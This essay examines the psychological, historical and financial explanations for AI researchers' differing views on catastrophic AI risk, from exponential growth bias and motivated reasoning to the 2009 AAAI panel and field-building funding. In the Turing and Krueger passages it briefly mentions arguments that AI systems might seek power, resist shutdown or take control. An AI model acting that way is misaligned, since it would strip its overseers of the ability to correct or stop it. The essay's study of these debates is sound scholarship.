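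Forecasting errors about AI are weak evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. This bias could have caused the error, but so could failing to foresee a new technique or a surge in spending. MMLU scores are also a poor example of exponential growth because they cannot exceed 100%.

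Someone can also understand exponential growth and still deny that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani re-examined data that the evaluation group METR had read as exponential growth since 2019. They fitted an S-shaped curve and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. Their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They disagreed with METR about which curve fits the data, and a failure to grasp compounding doesn't explain that kind of disagreement.

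### Distance, and believing without feeling

According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, happen to other people, or seem unlikely. For example, people think of a wedding next year in terms of love and celebration, but the day before it they think about how to get there from the hotel. The economist Robin Hanson popularised the idea as a contrast between "near" and "far" thinking. He argued that people picture the distant future in broad categories and ideals, with too little practical detail. On this view, a researcher could accept that AI may one day be dangerous without considering that danger in any practical decision.

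The theory did poorly in its largest test. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported in 1998 that people thought more about an action's purpose and less about its steps when the action was further in the future. The effect was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 2,941 people and found an effect of 0.08. The experiment was part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the original study. Making an event less likely had an effect of 0.03.

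*Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had already argued on statistical grounds that the many published successes were not credible evidence, and offered this as a prediction of the multi-laboratory project's result. Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers, and that some instructions were weak or confusing. They also reported a new experiment that did find the effect of time. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, found that people link words about the future with abstract nouns, but saw little sign of such a link for the past, which should be just as distant. The effect of time may be real under the right conditions, but an effect that disappears so easily is a poor explanation for the opinions of a whole profession.

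Experiments on climate change are more similar to the AI case. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes one in which people marked the year 2020 on a line that began in 2010 and ended in either 2025 or 2085. The longer line made 2020 feel closer, and people who felt closer to it reported stronger intentions to act. Findings on the environment as a whole are less clear. In Field's small experiment, the vivid account of near-term AGI barely changed readers' opinions.

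Even if the general theory is wrong, some people do report accepting an argument about AI that doesn't feel real to them. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that when he first heard about the danger in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later came to take the argument seriously and to work on it, but it still felt unreal. When he asked a colleague how to picture an AI killing people, the colleague answered "whirling knives". The language models of 2023 were about as good as he had expected, but he became more frightened anyway when they arrived.

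Carlsmith thinks this was a mistake, and he uses probability theory to show why. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a coming model will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their figure today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But if they won't feel the fear until the model arrives, they may now imagine saying 20% instead of 50%, and so answer 18%.

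It follows that nobody should see more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will later grow x times. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever say 10%. Someone who is 99.99% certain of doom should likewise see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%. Carlsmith once put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that he would be about 92% confident of safety when he met such a system. He decided that he would be far more scared than that, and that 5% had been too low.

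This argument works only for someone who trusts their later feelings. Carlsmith mentions people with a phobia of flying, who know they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on board and so should not raise their estimate in advance. He expects his future self to be better informed about AI. That is reasonable if the fear comes from new information, but doubtful if it comes from being near something impressive.

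Unlike most testimony, Carlsmith's account suggests a test. Before a major release, someone could ask researchers what they expect the model to do and how worried they would be if it did that. After the release, they could ask the same researchers how worried they are. A researcher who correctly predicted the model's abilities but became much more worried than they had said they would be would fit the pattern Carlsmith describes.

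### Protecting a life's work

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Ziva Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. Since everyone read the same article, the difference presumably came from what the conclusion would mean for the reader.

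The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, applies this to AI researchers, whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI development continuing. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth. Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers expressed concern that a paper on deliberately malicious AI might affect the field's funding. This shows that they had a motive to discourage discussion of the subject, but not that the motive changed what they believed. His diagnosis also assumes much of what is in dispute. He describes sceptics as doubting a scientific consensus, but he mainly means the consensus of the AI safety community, whose members largely joined because they were worried.

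Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, describes the motive from his own experience in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He says he read Stuart Russell's book on the control problem before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument intellectually, but carried on with his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thinks people who want to see themselves as good find it painful to consider that their work may be destructive, so they reach for reassuring arguments. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

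Bengio's essay also gives an ordinary reason for his change of mind, new evidence about AI's abilities. Before 2023 he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent. When ChatGPT came out he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities had impressed him. After GPT-4 he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. A person with no emotional stake could have made the same change for the same reasons. His account shows that a leading researcher felt the pull of self-image, but not how much it affected him compared with the evidence. He also wrote it after changing his mind, when his old view was bound to look like avoidance. He admits that biases probably still affect his thinking, and he criticises both certainty of doom and ridicule of other people's views as science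 fiction.

If this motive explained much of researchers' calm, the people with the most to lose should be the calmest. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else, and industry researchers about as worried as academics. Citations and employers are crude measures of what someone has at stake, and a company can also profit from talk about how powerful its products are. So these figures are evidence against a simple version of the explanation, but they don't rule it out.

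Evidence from other sciences suggests that the motive may affect what people say more than what they think. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* contains 13 statements by psychologists about how they lost confidence in one of their own published findings. A survey across disciplines suggested that many scientists have had the same experience and that few have made it public. If AI researchers behave the same way, their public statements will lag behind their private doubts.

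### Explanations of the fear

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng asks why people who know a lot about AI describe takeover scenarios that he considers closer to science fiction than to science. He suggests several incentives. Large companies can use fear to win regulations that burden their competitors, start-ups can suggest to investors that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot, and legislators can present themselves as saviours. Ng also says he has watched people start with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks that once they have taken a public position, the wish to stay consistent keeps them moving in the same direction.

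All this is plausible, but Ng names no one and gives no figures. Incentives also explain some people's worry much better than others'. A chief executive who warns about AI may be advertising it, but an employee who resigns over the danger gives up a salary, even if they gain some attention. Ng is open about his own commitments. He strongly supports open-source AI and argues that exaggerated fears lead to rules that would harm it.

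In the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we’re afraid of robots* (2020), the psychologist Iris Berent traces this fear to human nature. She argues that people intuitively apply different rules to objects and to beings with minds, so they are astonished when a ball starts rolling by itself but not when a person gets up and walks to the fridge. An AI system blurs this distinction because it is a manufactured object that behaves as if it thinks. Berent believes that people resolve the conflict by giving the machine an immaterial mind with a will of its own, and then see an obedient servant as a potential rebel. She points out that stories about the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and rebels, are far older than computers.

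Berent cites extensive testing in many kinds of society for the claim that people intuitively separate minds from bodies, but she supports the step from that intuition to the fear of rebellion with stories. Her theory may well help explain why the public finds killer robots gripping. It is less convincing about experts, because their main arguments don't assume an immaterial mind. Russell, for example, worries that a system will pursue exactly the goal people gave it, which it could do without a will of its own. Berent also judged in 2020 that takeover was nowhere in sight, partly because Siri listed McDonald's restaurants when someone asked for restaurants other than McDonald's. Current chatbots generally handle such requests.

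Other people suspect that those who worry about AI enjoy feeling important, since someone who believes the world is in danger can also believe they are helping to save it. Yampolskiy's collection of insults aimed at AI safety experts includes "megalomaniacal", but there is little evidence for this explanation. There is slightly more evidence that a wish to belong plays a part. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) describes social pressure in his own circle to accept an argument that Carlsmith's way of estimating the risk was biased, when he would have preferred to give that argument some weight in his calculations. This is one person's impression, and the academics who told Field, Douglas and Krueger about pressure in the opposite direction were also giving their impressions.

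### What the cause of a belief can show

Even if every one of these explanations were correct, we still wouldn't know whether advanced AI is dangerous. Judging a belief true or false by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Tobacco companies had an obvious motive for saying that cigarettes were safe, but they would have had the same motive if cigarettes had been harmless. It took medical evidence to show that they were wrong. Berent accepts this limit, and writes that nothing in her theory proves a robot rebellion impossible. Ng says that individual motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

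The cause of a belief matters when other people take the belief on trust. Survey medians are useful only if respondents' answers reflect what they know about AI. If the answers mainly reflected career interests, the medians would deserve less weight, but extinction would be no more or less likely.

When someone gives an argument, readers can examine it directly. *Why They Disagree* analyses 209 conclusions about existential risk by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and finds that they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun agree about what current systems can do and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Their stated reasons may not be what originally persuaded them, but evidence can still settle the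 questions they disagree about.

Psychological explanations are also easy to reverse, as the table shows. Some of them at least make predictions that could fail.

| Explanation | Used against people who dismiss the danger | Used against people who fear it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurdity | A machine takeover feels strange to them | In a worried circle, a future without catastrophe feels strange | People find a strange and a familiar wording of the same claim equally likely |
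| Exponential growth | They underestimate compounding progress | They expect exponentials and miss a curve that is levelling off | Forecasts stay the same when people see the growth in an easier form |
| Distance | A remote danger seems unreal to them | They overlook practical obstacles in a remote future | Moving an event closer in time doesn't change how people think about it |
| Protecting one's work | They have built careers on AI | They have built careers on warning about AI | People with more at stake hold the same views as people with less |
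| Intuitions about minds | They feel that mere matter cannot think | They feel that a thinking object must have a will | People with stronger intuitions of this kind have the same views about AI as everyone else |
| Importance and belonging | They want the respect of sceptical colleagues | They want to save the world alongside their friends | Hard to specify |

Explanations based on the desire to feel important or to belong are the hardest to test because they fit almost any behaviour. For example, someone could attribute speaking out to a wish for attention and keeping quiet to a wish for approval. Exponential growth bias is the best explanation to test on AI researchers, because it has held up in many tests on other people and psychologists know how to reduce it.

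Such a study could recruit people who have published at the leading AI conferences and show them all the same record of progress, such as the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Half would read that this length grows by 12.2% a month, and half that it doubles every six months, which is the same rate. Everyone would then say how many times as long the tasks would be in three years if the trend continued exactly (the correct answer is about 64). They would also estimate how likely the trend is to continue, and how likely AI is to make technological progress ten times faster within five years.

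If researchers got the calculation right in both versions, the bias could hardly explain their scepticism. If giving them the doubling time improved their arithmetic but did not change their forecasts, they would have the bias, but something else would explain their scepticism. The explanation would gain real support only if the doubling time improved their arithmetic and led them to forecast faster progress, without changing how long they expected the trend to last.

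The study would need more people than Field's experiment had. If 30% of researchers underestimated the growth when reading percentages and 20% did when reading doubling times, the study would need about 580 people, split evenly between the two formats, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI Impacts received nearly five times that many responses in 2023. Another group could see a record of progress that is starting to level off. If the most worried researchers extended it as an exponential, they would be making the opposite mistake of overestimating growth.

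## How did such talk become professionally risky, and does it remain so?

A remark about superintelligence is ordinary conversation at an AI company but an embarrassment in some university departments. The history of the profession explains this difference better than mental habits, which are much the same everywhere. AI researchers were already dismissing such talk around 1960, when the field was young and hopeful. Broken promises and lost grants in the 1970s and 1980s then gave them a practical reason to avoid it. The professional risk persists in parts of academia but has mostly gone from the leading companies, and in some policy circles it now falls on the sceptics.

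### Doubts that came before the failures

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and should be expected to take control eventually. He predicted "great opposition" to building them, partly from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* for the idea of machines in control, so the subject was linked with fiction from the start.

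The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the worry more specific in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine, machines work so fast that the understanding may come after the damage. His main example was a checkers program that learned to play well enough to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also drew on stories, such as that of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. He complained that many people had already "pooh-poohed" the danger because they assumed that a machine could produce only what someone had put into it.

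Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a famous program of this kind, and he drew the opposite conclusion. He replied in *Science* four months later that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

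Samuel's scepticism was reasoned, but it missed Wiener's point that a machine with no will of its own can still carry out a bad instruction faster than anyone can correct it. He was less patient in some later comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, and referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel allowed one exception when the journalist Gilbert Burck interviewed researchers for *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). He accepted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total is right only if each of the brain's 10 billion cells connects to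 all the others. With 10,000 connections per cell, the highest figure Burck gives, the cost is about $1 trillion, a million times less.

I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that machines designing better machines could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, he found it "curious" that people made the point so seldom "outside of science fiction". Scientists were already neglecting the subject years before AI's first funding collapse, so the collapse cannot be what first made them dismiss it.

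### Promises and lost funding

Other researchers were meanwhile making ambitious predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He still stood by the list when Burck spoke to him in 1964, though the chess prediction took until 1997 to come true. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. He thought a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard.

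In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded British research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. After two months' work, he wrote in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that most people in the field admitted to a "pronounced feeling of disappointment", and that the failure of inflated public predictions had added to their embarrassment. He mainly blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows so fast that a method that works on a table of toy blocks fails in a real room.

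Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He answered that it would be wise to compare past predictions with what had happened, which is a fair appeal to a base rate. But he also speculated that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, an idea he admitted was highly uncertain, and he connected the appeal of robots with *Frankenstein* and science fiction. Neither idea has any bearing on what machines would be able to do by 2000.

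British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. When large-scale support returned in the 1980s, it was for "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the term "AI". In the United States, the military research agency DARPA cut its AI contracts in the mid-1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec later blamed his colleagues for promising more in each new proposal because they felt they couldn't promise less than in the last one. Congress had also told DARPA in 1969 to pay only for work with a direct military purpose, so broken promises were only part of the cause. A second collapse began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers failed.

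How much this discouraged researchers is debatable. The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s, since membership of the main American society for AI specialists grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. The cuts fell on a few large laboratories. If Haigh is right, people could still have a career in AI, but making grand claims for it had become risky.

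In 2005 the New York Times article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* reported that five robot vehicles had just completed a 132-mile desert course. Even while reporting this success, it described AI as a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered". By then some computer scientists had spent years avoiding the words "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. They called their work machine learning, pattern recognition or other names that described something a reviewer could check. Nobody seems to have measured how common this was, and the evidence linking it to earlier funding cuts is mostly people's recollections.

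As researchers left the subject, novelists and futurists took it over. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay appears in The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effect of Good's idea. The idea became harder for scientists to raise because it was now associated with novelists.

### The 2009 panel

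AAAI, the field's main scientific society, took up the subject again in 2008, when it asked a panel of leading researchers to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that panel members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and any large-scale loss of control.

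The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and agreed that research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable. Some members also wanted work to define an intelligence explosion better, which they expected to improve understanding of how likely one was. Yet the group suggested telling the public straight away, before that work was done, that radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz and Selman support this judgment mainly by saying that progress had been steady and, to many researchers, disappointingly slow.

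Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, returned to it about five years later in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Since then, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because of progress in machine perception. After more than fifty years, computers were beginning to see and hear, thanks to neural networks, which many researchers had given up on years before. So evidence did reduce part of the profession's scepticism. But the argument about an intelligence explosion hadn't changed between 2009 and 2014, and many who now took it seriously could have examined it earlier.

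### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for the ways scientists separate science from what they regard as non-science. He noticed that they draw the line differently for different rivals. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he competed with the church for authority, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he competed with engineers. Gieryn argued that scientists draw these boundaries to expand their authority, expel rivals and protect their independence.

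Boundary-work can keep out bad ideas. Another of Gieryn's cases is phrenology, the mistaken belief that a person's character can be read from the shape of the skull. Its followers failed to win a place in the science of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Calling something boundary-work therefore doesn't settle whether scientists are right to do it.

In their 2009 summary, for example, Horvitz and Selman contrast a "panel of experts" with "futurists and science-fiction authors". They name the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov but not Turing, Wiener or Good, even though the idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good, a working scientist.

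Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* appeared in March 2015, after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned about AI. Dileep George, who had co-founded an AI company, told the magazine that researchers had to teach the public the difference "between Hollywood and reality". Yoshua Bengio worried that fear-mongering could turn away investors and students, and that someone who believed it might attack researchers. Protecting a field's money and recruits is the kind of motive Gieryn described. That motive doesn't show that Bengio was insincere, since he thought at the time that human-level AI was very far off.

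That same month Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke implies that nobody can do useful work on a problem so far ahead. Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. The two men disagree about whether safety is a problem for later or part of designing AI. Ng's joke spread much further than any careful statement of his view, and a student who heard it could easily conclude that the subject was ridiculous.

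In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle what experts thought by asking 193 AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. MIT Technology Review published the results under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. One fellow had called the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger famous, a "professional scare monger".

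Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered in the same magazine. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects it in 40 years can still think it a grave threat and want to start preparing now. They were right, and three-quarters of the fellows did expect it to arrive eventually. Etzioni's survey was still decent evidence for the narrower claim that few senior researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was close.

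AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Etzioni, Ng and Thomas Dietterich, who later declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, as members of the 2009 panel. This group is small, which is a reason not to count each of their statements as a separate sign of what the field thought.

Like the sceptics, people who warned about AI wanted their views to be seen as science rather than Hollywood fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to speed up AI, but the research group later turned to studying its dangers. It described its interest as "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". It called robot rebellions science fiction, and said the real danger was machines that need the same scarce resources as people.

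### An insider's explanation

David Krueger, an AI researcher who takes the risk of extinction seriously, described the stigma in *Facing AI extinction* (2023). He wrote that before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime and assumed that researchers must have good reasons for being calm. After ten years in the field, he had decided that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several rounds of hype had failed, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded at replicating human intelligence. They worked instead on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were, in his view, too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction.

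This explanation fits the history fairly well from the 1970s onwards, but it doesn't account for Samuel's objections in 1960 or for why Good found so few scientists discussing the subject in 1965. It also makes narrower ambitions seem less reasonable than they were. A researcher in 1995 who chose to work on speech recognition over general intelligence made a good choice, whatever the reason. The step from "we can't build this now" to "nobody should think about what it would do" is harder to defend.

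Krueger also thinks researchers often do not know the arguments they dismiss. Field's later survey found that most respondents barely knew the basic terms of AI safety, which is consistent with Krueger's view.

### What 25 researchers said in 2025

Krueger later supervised the interviews in which researchers described the risk of seeming a "crackpot". Field and colleagues invited 182 people, interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each, and published the results in March 2026. Seven of the 25 had written papers on self-improving AI or on automating research, and eight came from conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through personal contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and through participants who suggested colleagues likely to disagree with them. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine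 were at universities. The rest came from other firms and non-profit organisations.

Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path from today's coding tools to AI that can do AI research. University researchers more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas would overcome. A PhD student argued, for example, that models could produce easy ideas but not ones that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can recognise those in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company researcher criticised the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected gradual change. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Since only 14 participants had never worked at a leading company, at least two of the doubters must have.

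The two groups also differed in how freely they talked about recursive improvement. A company researcher said that even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI discussed it at work. A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." The student who feared being thought a crackpot said that people in Silicon Valley discussed the same ideas freely.

Location also mattered. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies wanted to make money from applications. Some participants reported similar doubts in Germany and the United Kingdom. Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative because it comes from only a few people.

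These interviews are good evidence that some academics feel a professional risk, but only weak evidence of how large that risk is. The company researcher who mentioned lost funding was imagining what people in universities would say, and ended with "or something". Field and colleagues describe no actual case of someone losing a grant, a job or a publication over the subject. A researcher could also avoid a topic because it seems a poor use of time, and later say they feared how colleagues would react.

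The sample leaned towards people who take the subject seriously. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so that share is not a reliable estimate for the profession as a whole. The number of sceptics is also uncertain. Field and colleagues count two participants who clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but elsewhere write that all but one accepted the possibility. The team also used Claude, made by one of the companies in the study, to classify participants' positions for the charts.

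Such talk may also have become less risky since then. Field and colleagues mention that ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. A student who presents there gets a conventional publication. In July 2026 more than a thousand company employees publicly warned about automated AI research, which would have been hard to imagine in 2009.

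In some places, scepticism about speculative AI futures is now the embarrassing position. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio describes attending conferences on AGI risk. He writes that a sceptic is the worst thing to be in that world, and that people who raise doubts in policy meetings first apologise for sounding like sceptics. Like the crackpot remark, this is one person's impression of a group. If both impressions are accurate, researchers on each side are adjusting what they say to suit the people around them.

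### Does everyone think that nobody else is worried?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks the others do not. If this were true of AI researchers, we could learn little from the silence in universities about what people there believe.

The best-known illustration is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it, only 10% did. When all three people in the room were real participants, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of groups. If each of the three had behaved like a student alone, the figure would have been about 98% (1 − 0.25³).

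Each student presumably tried to look calm while checking whether the others were alarmed, and saw only calm faces. Those who stayed put said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning fumes. Other people's calm had helped to persuade them that the building wasn't on fire. Krueger similarly remembers assuming that his colleagues had good reasons. An anonymous survey may therefore not undo the effect, because people who formed their opinion from others' silence will report it sincerely.

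Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm rarely gives people much new information. It works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought that no event would make it similarly acceptable to act on AGI, and that respectable people would keep calling it distant until it was very close.

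The comparison is limited because the students had only a few minutes to interpret the smoke, whereas AI researchers have had years and can read each other's arguments. Calm is also often correct, since most strange smells in a building are not fires. The essay gives a reason why researchers' calm might be uninformative, but it doesn't show that they are privately alarmed.

In 2022, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language, what they thought and what they believed their colleagues thought. Of the active NLP researchers who answered, 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for the field, and 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey took place months before the release of ChatGPT, so these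 views were more common than the public mood of the time would suggest.

Researchers did misjudge each other, sometimes badly. Only 17% agreed that existing methods, with enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but researchers had guessed that 47% would. They also underestimated how many colleagues valued linguistic theory and work with other disciplines. Their clearest error was thinking that an ambitious view of AI was far more popular than it was, perhaps because its supporters were prominent. That is the opposite of the error in Yudkowsky's story. The mismatches that Michael and colleagues emphasise concern methods, and none shows that researchers underestimate each other's fear of catastrophe.

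Field and colleagues found a little evidence against pluralistic ignorance. Their participants generally thought that their colleagues shared their views on the risks, which is the reverse of what pluralistic ignorance predicts, although people can also overestimate how many others agree with them. The next AI Impacts survey could easily ask researchers for both their own probability of extinction and their guess at the median answer. If the guesses were far below the real median, they would be the first direct evidence of pluralistic ignorance about extinction risk.

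### The case that belief pays

Supporters of the rival account start from money and recruitment to explain why people take speculative futures seriously, and they don't need to accuse anyone of lying.

AI companies need investors to believe that the technology will transform the economy. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations. Warning of an intelligence explosion advertises the technology as well as promising one does, because no imaginable product would be more valuable. Prospect makes this point about "boosters" and "doomers", who disagree about whether AI will save or destroy humanity but agree that it is immensely powerful. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna develop the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which treats both attitudes as hype and recommends ridicule as one way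 to resist it.

Much of the difference in opinion between AI companies and universities comes from who chooses to work there. Someone who thinks AI is about to change everything has a strong reason to join a leading company, while someone who finds the idea silly is likely to stay in a university. After a few years nearly everyone at the company is a believer, although no individual has changed their mind. Outsiders hear that the people closest to the technology are the most convinced, and take this as expert testimony. Prospect reports that Bender has complained about "how expertise is being constructed" in this way, with critics either missing from the news or confined to a sceptics' corner.

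Donors and online communities made the subject respectable before the AI companies were rich. Popular Science noted in 2015 that Musk had just given $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial. Two years later Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from AI, granted OpenAI $30 million. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community grew around such money, and argue that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce each other. A student can come across the idea on a forum, win a prize for an essay on it, receive a grant to study it and then take a job at a company or a think tank, advised throughout by people who already agree. The 25 interviews are also a product of this system, since the training programme that supplied some of the participants also funded the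 study.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the wish to build AGI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, which hopes to improve people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They connect these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same wealthy circles have funded both the race to build AGI and the effort to make it safe. They also argue that engineers should build systems for defined purposes, because a system meant to do everything can't be properly tested.

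All these critics think such talk does harm by drawing attention away from the people who hold power now. *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* similarly argues that AI futurism "deflected attention" from the military, political and economic interests promoting the technology.

### Replies

Money alone is a hard way to explain warnings about AI, because Turing, Wiener and Good described machines escaping human control before there was an AI industry to promote or a donor to please. In 1960, the researcher who denied the danger worked for IBM, the company with the most to gain from computers.

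Commercial interest also shifts between reassurance and alarm. In 2015 the head of Facebook's AI research, Yann LeCun, told Popular Science that human-level AI was difficult, if not hopeless, and that superintelligence was therefore not worth discussing for the foreseeable future. The founder who wanted to separate Hollywood from reality ran a start-up that needed investors. At the time, people in the industry thought frightening talk was bad for business. A critic can answer that fear became good for business once the products were impressive enough to make it credible. That is possible, but anyone who explains both reassurance and alarm as marketing needs to say in advance when to expect each.

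Salvaggio, who thinks AGI is a myth, describes the AI risk community as well-meaning experts and professionals rather than "cynics and frauds". He objects that they share a vocabulary that makes doubt sound unhelpful. This explanation is more plausible than a deliberate campaign, and it fits Ahmed and colleagues' description of a community whose members strengthen each other's beliefs.

But every research field has grants, prizes, forums and senior people who recruit the young. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also meet like-minded colleagues and receive money from people who think their subject matters. Ahmed and colleagues show how the belief spread, but concluding from this that it is false would be the genetic fallacy. The same goes for the history that Gebru and Torres trace. Their better argument, about testing systems with no defined purpose, does not depend on that history.

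Sceptics also have incentives. An academic whose grants, reputation and teaching rest on methods that large models have replaced has something to lose if the companies are right, and a critic of hype has readers who expect criticism.

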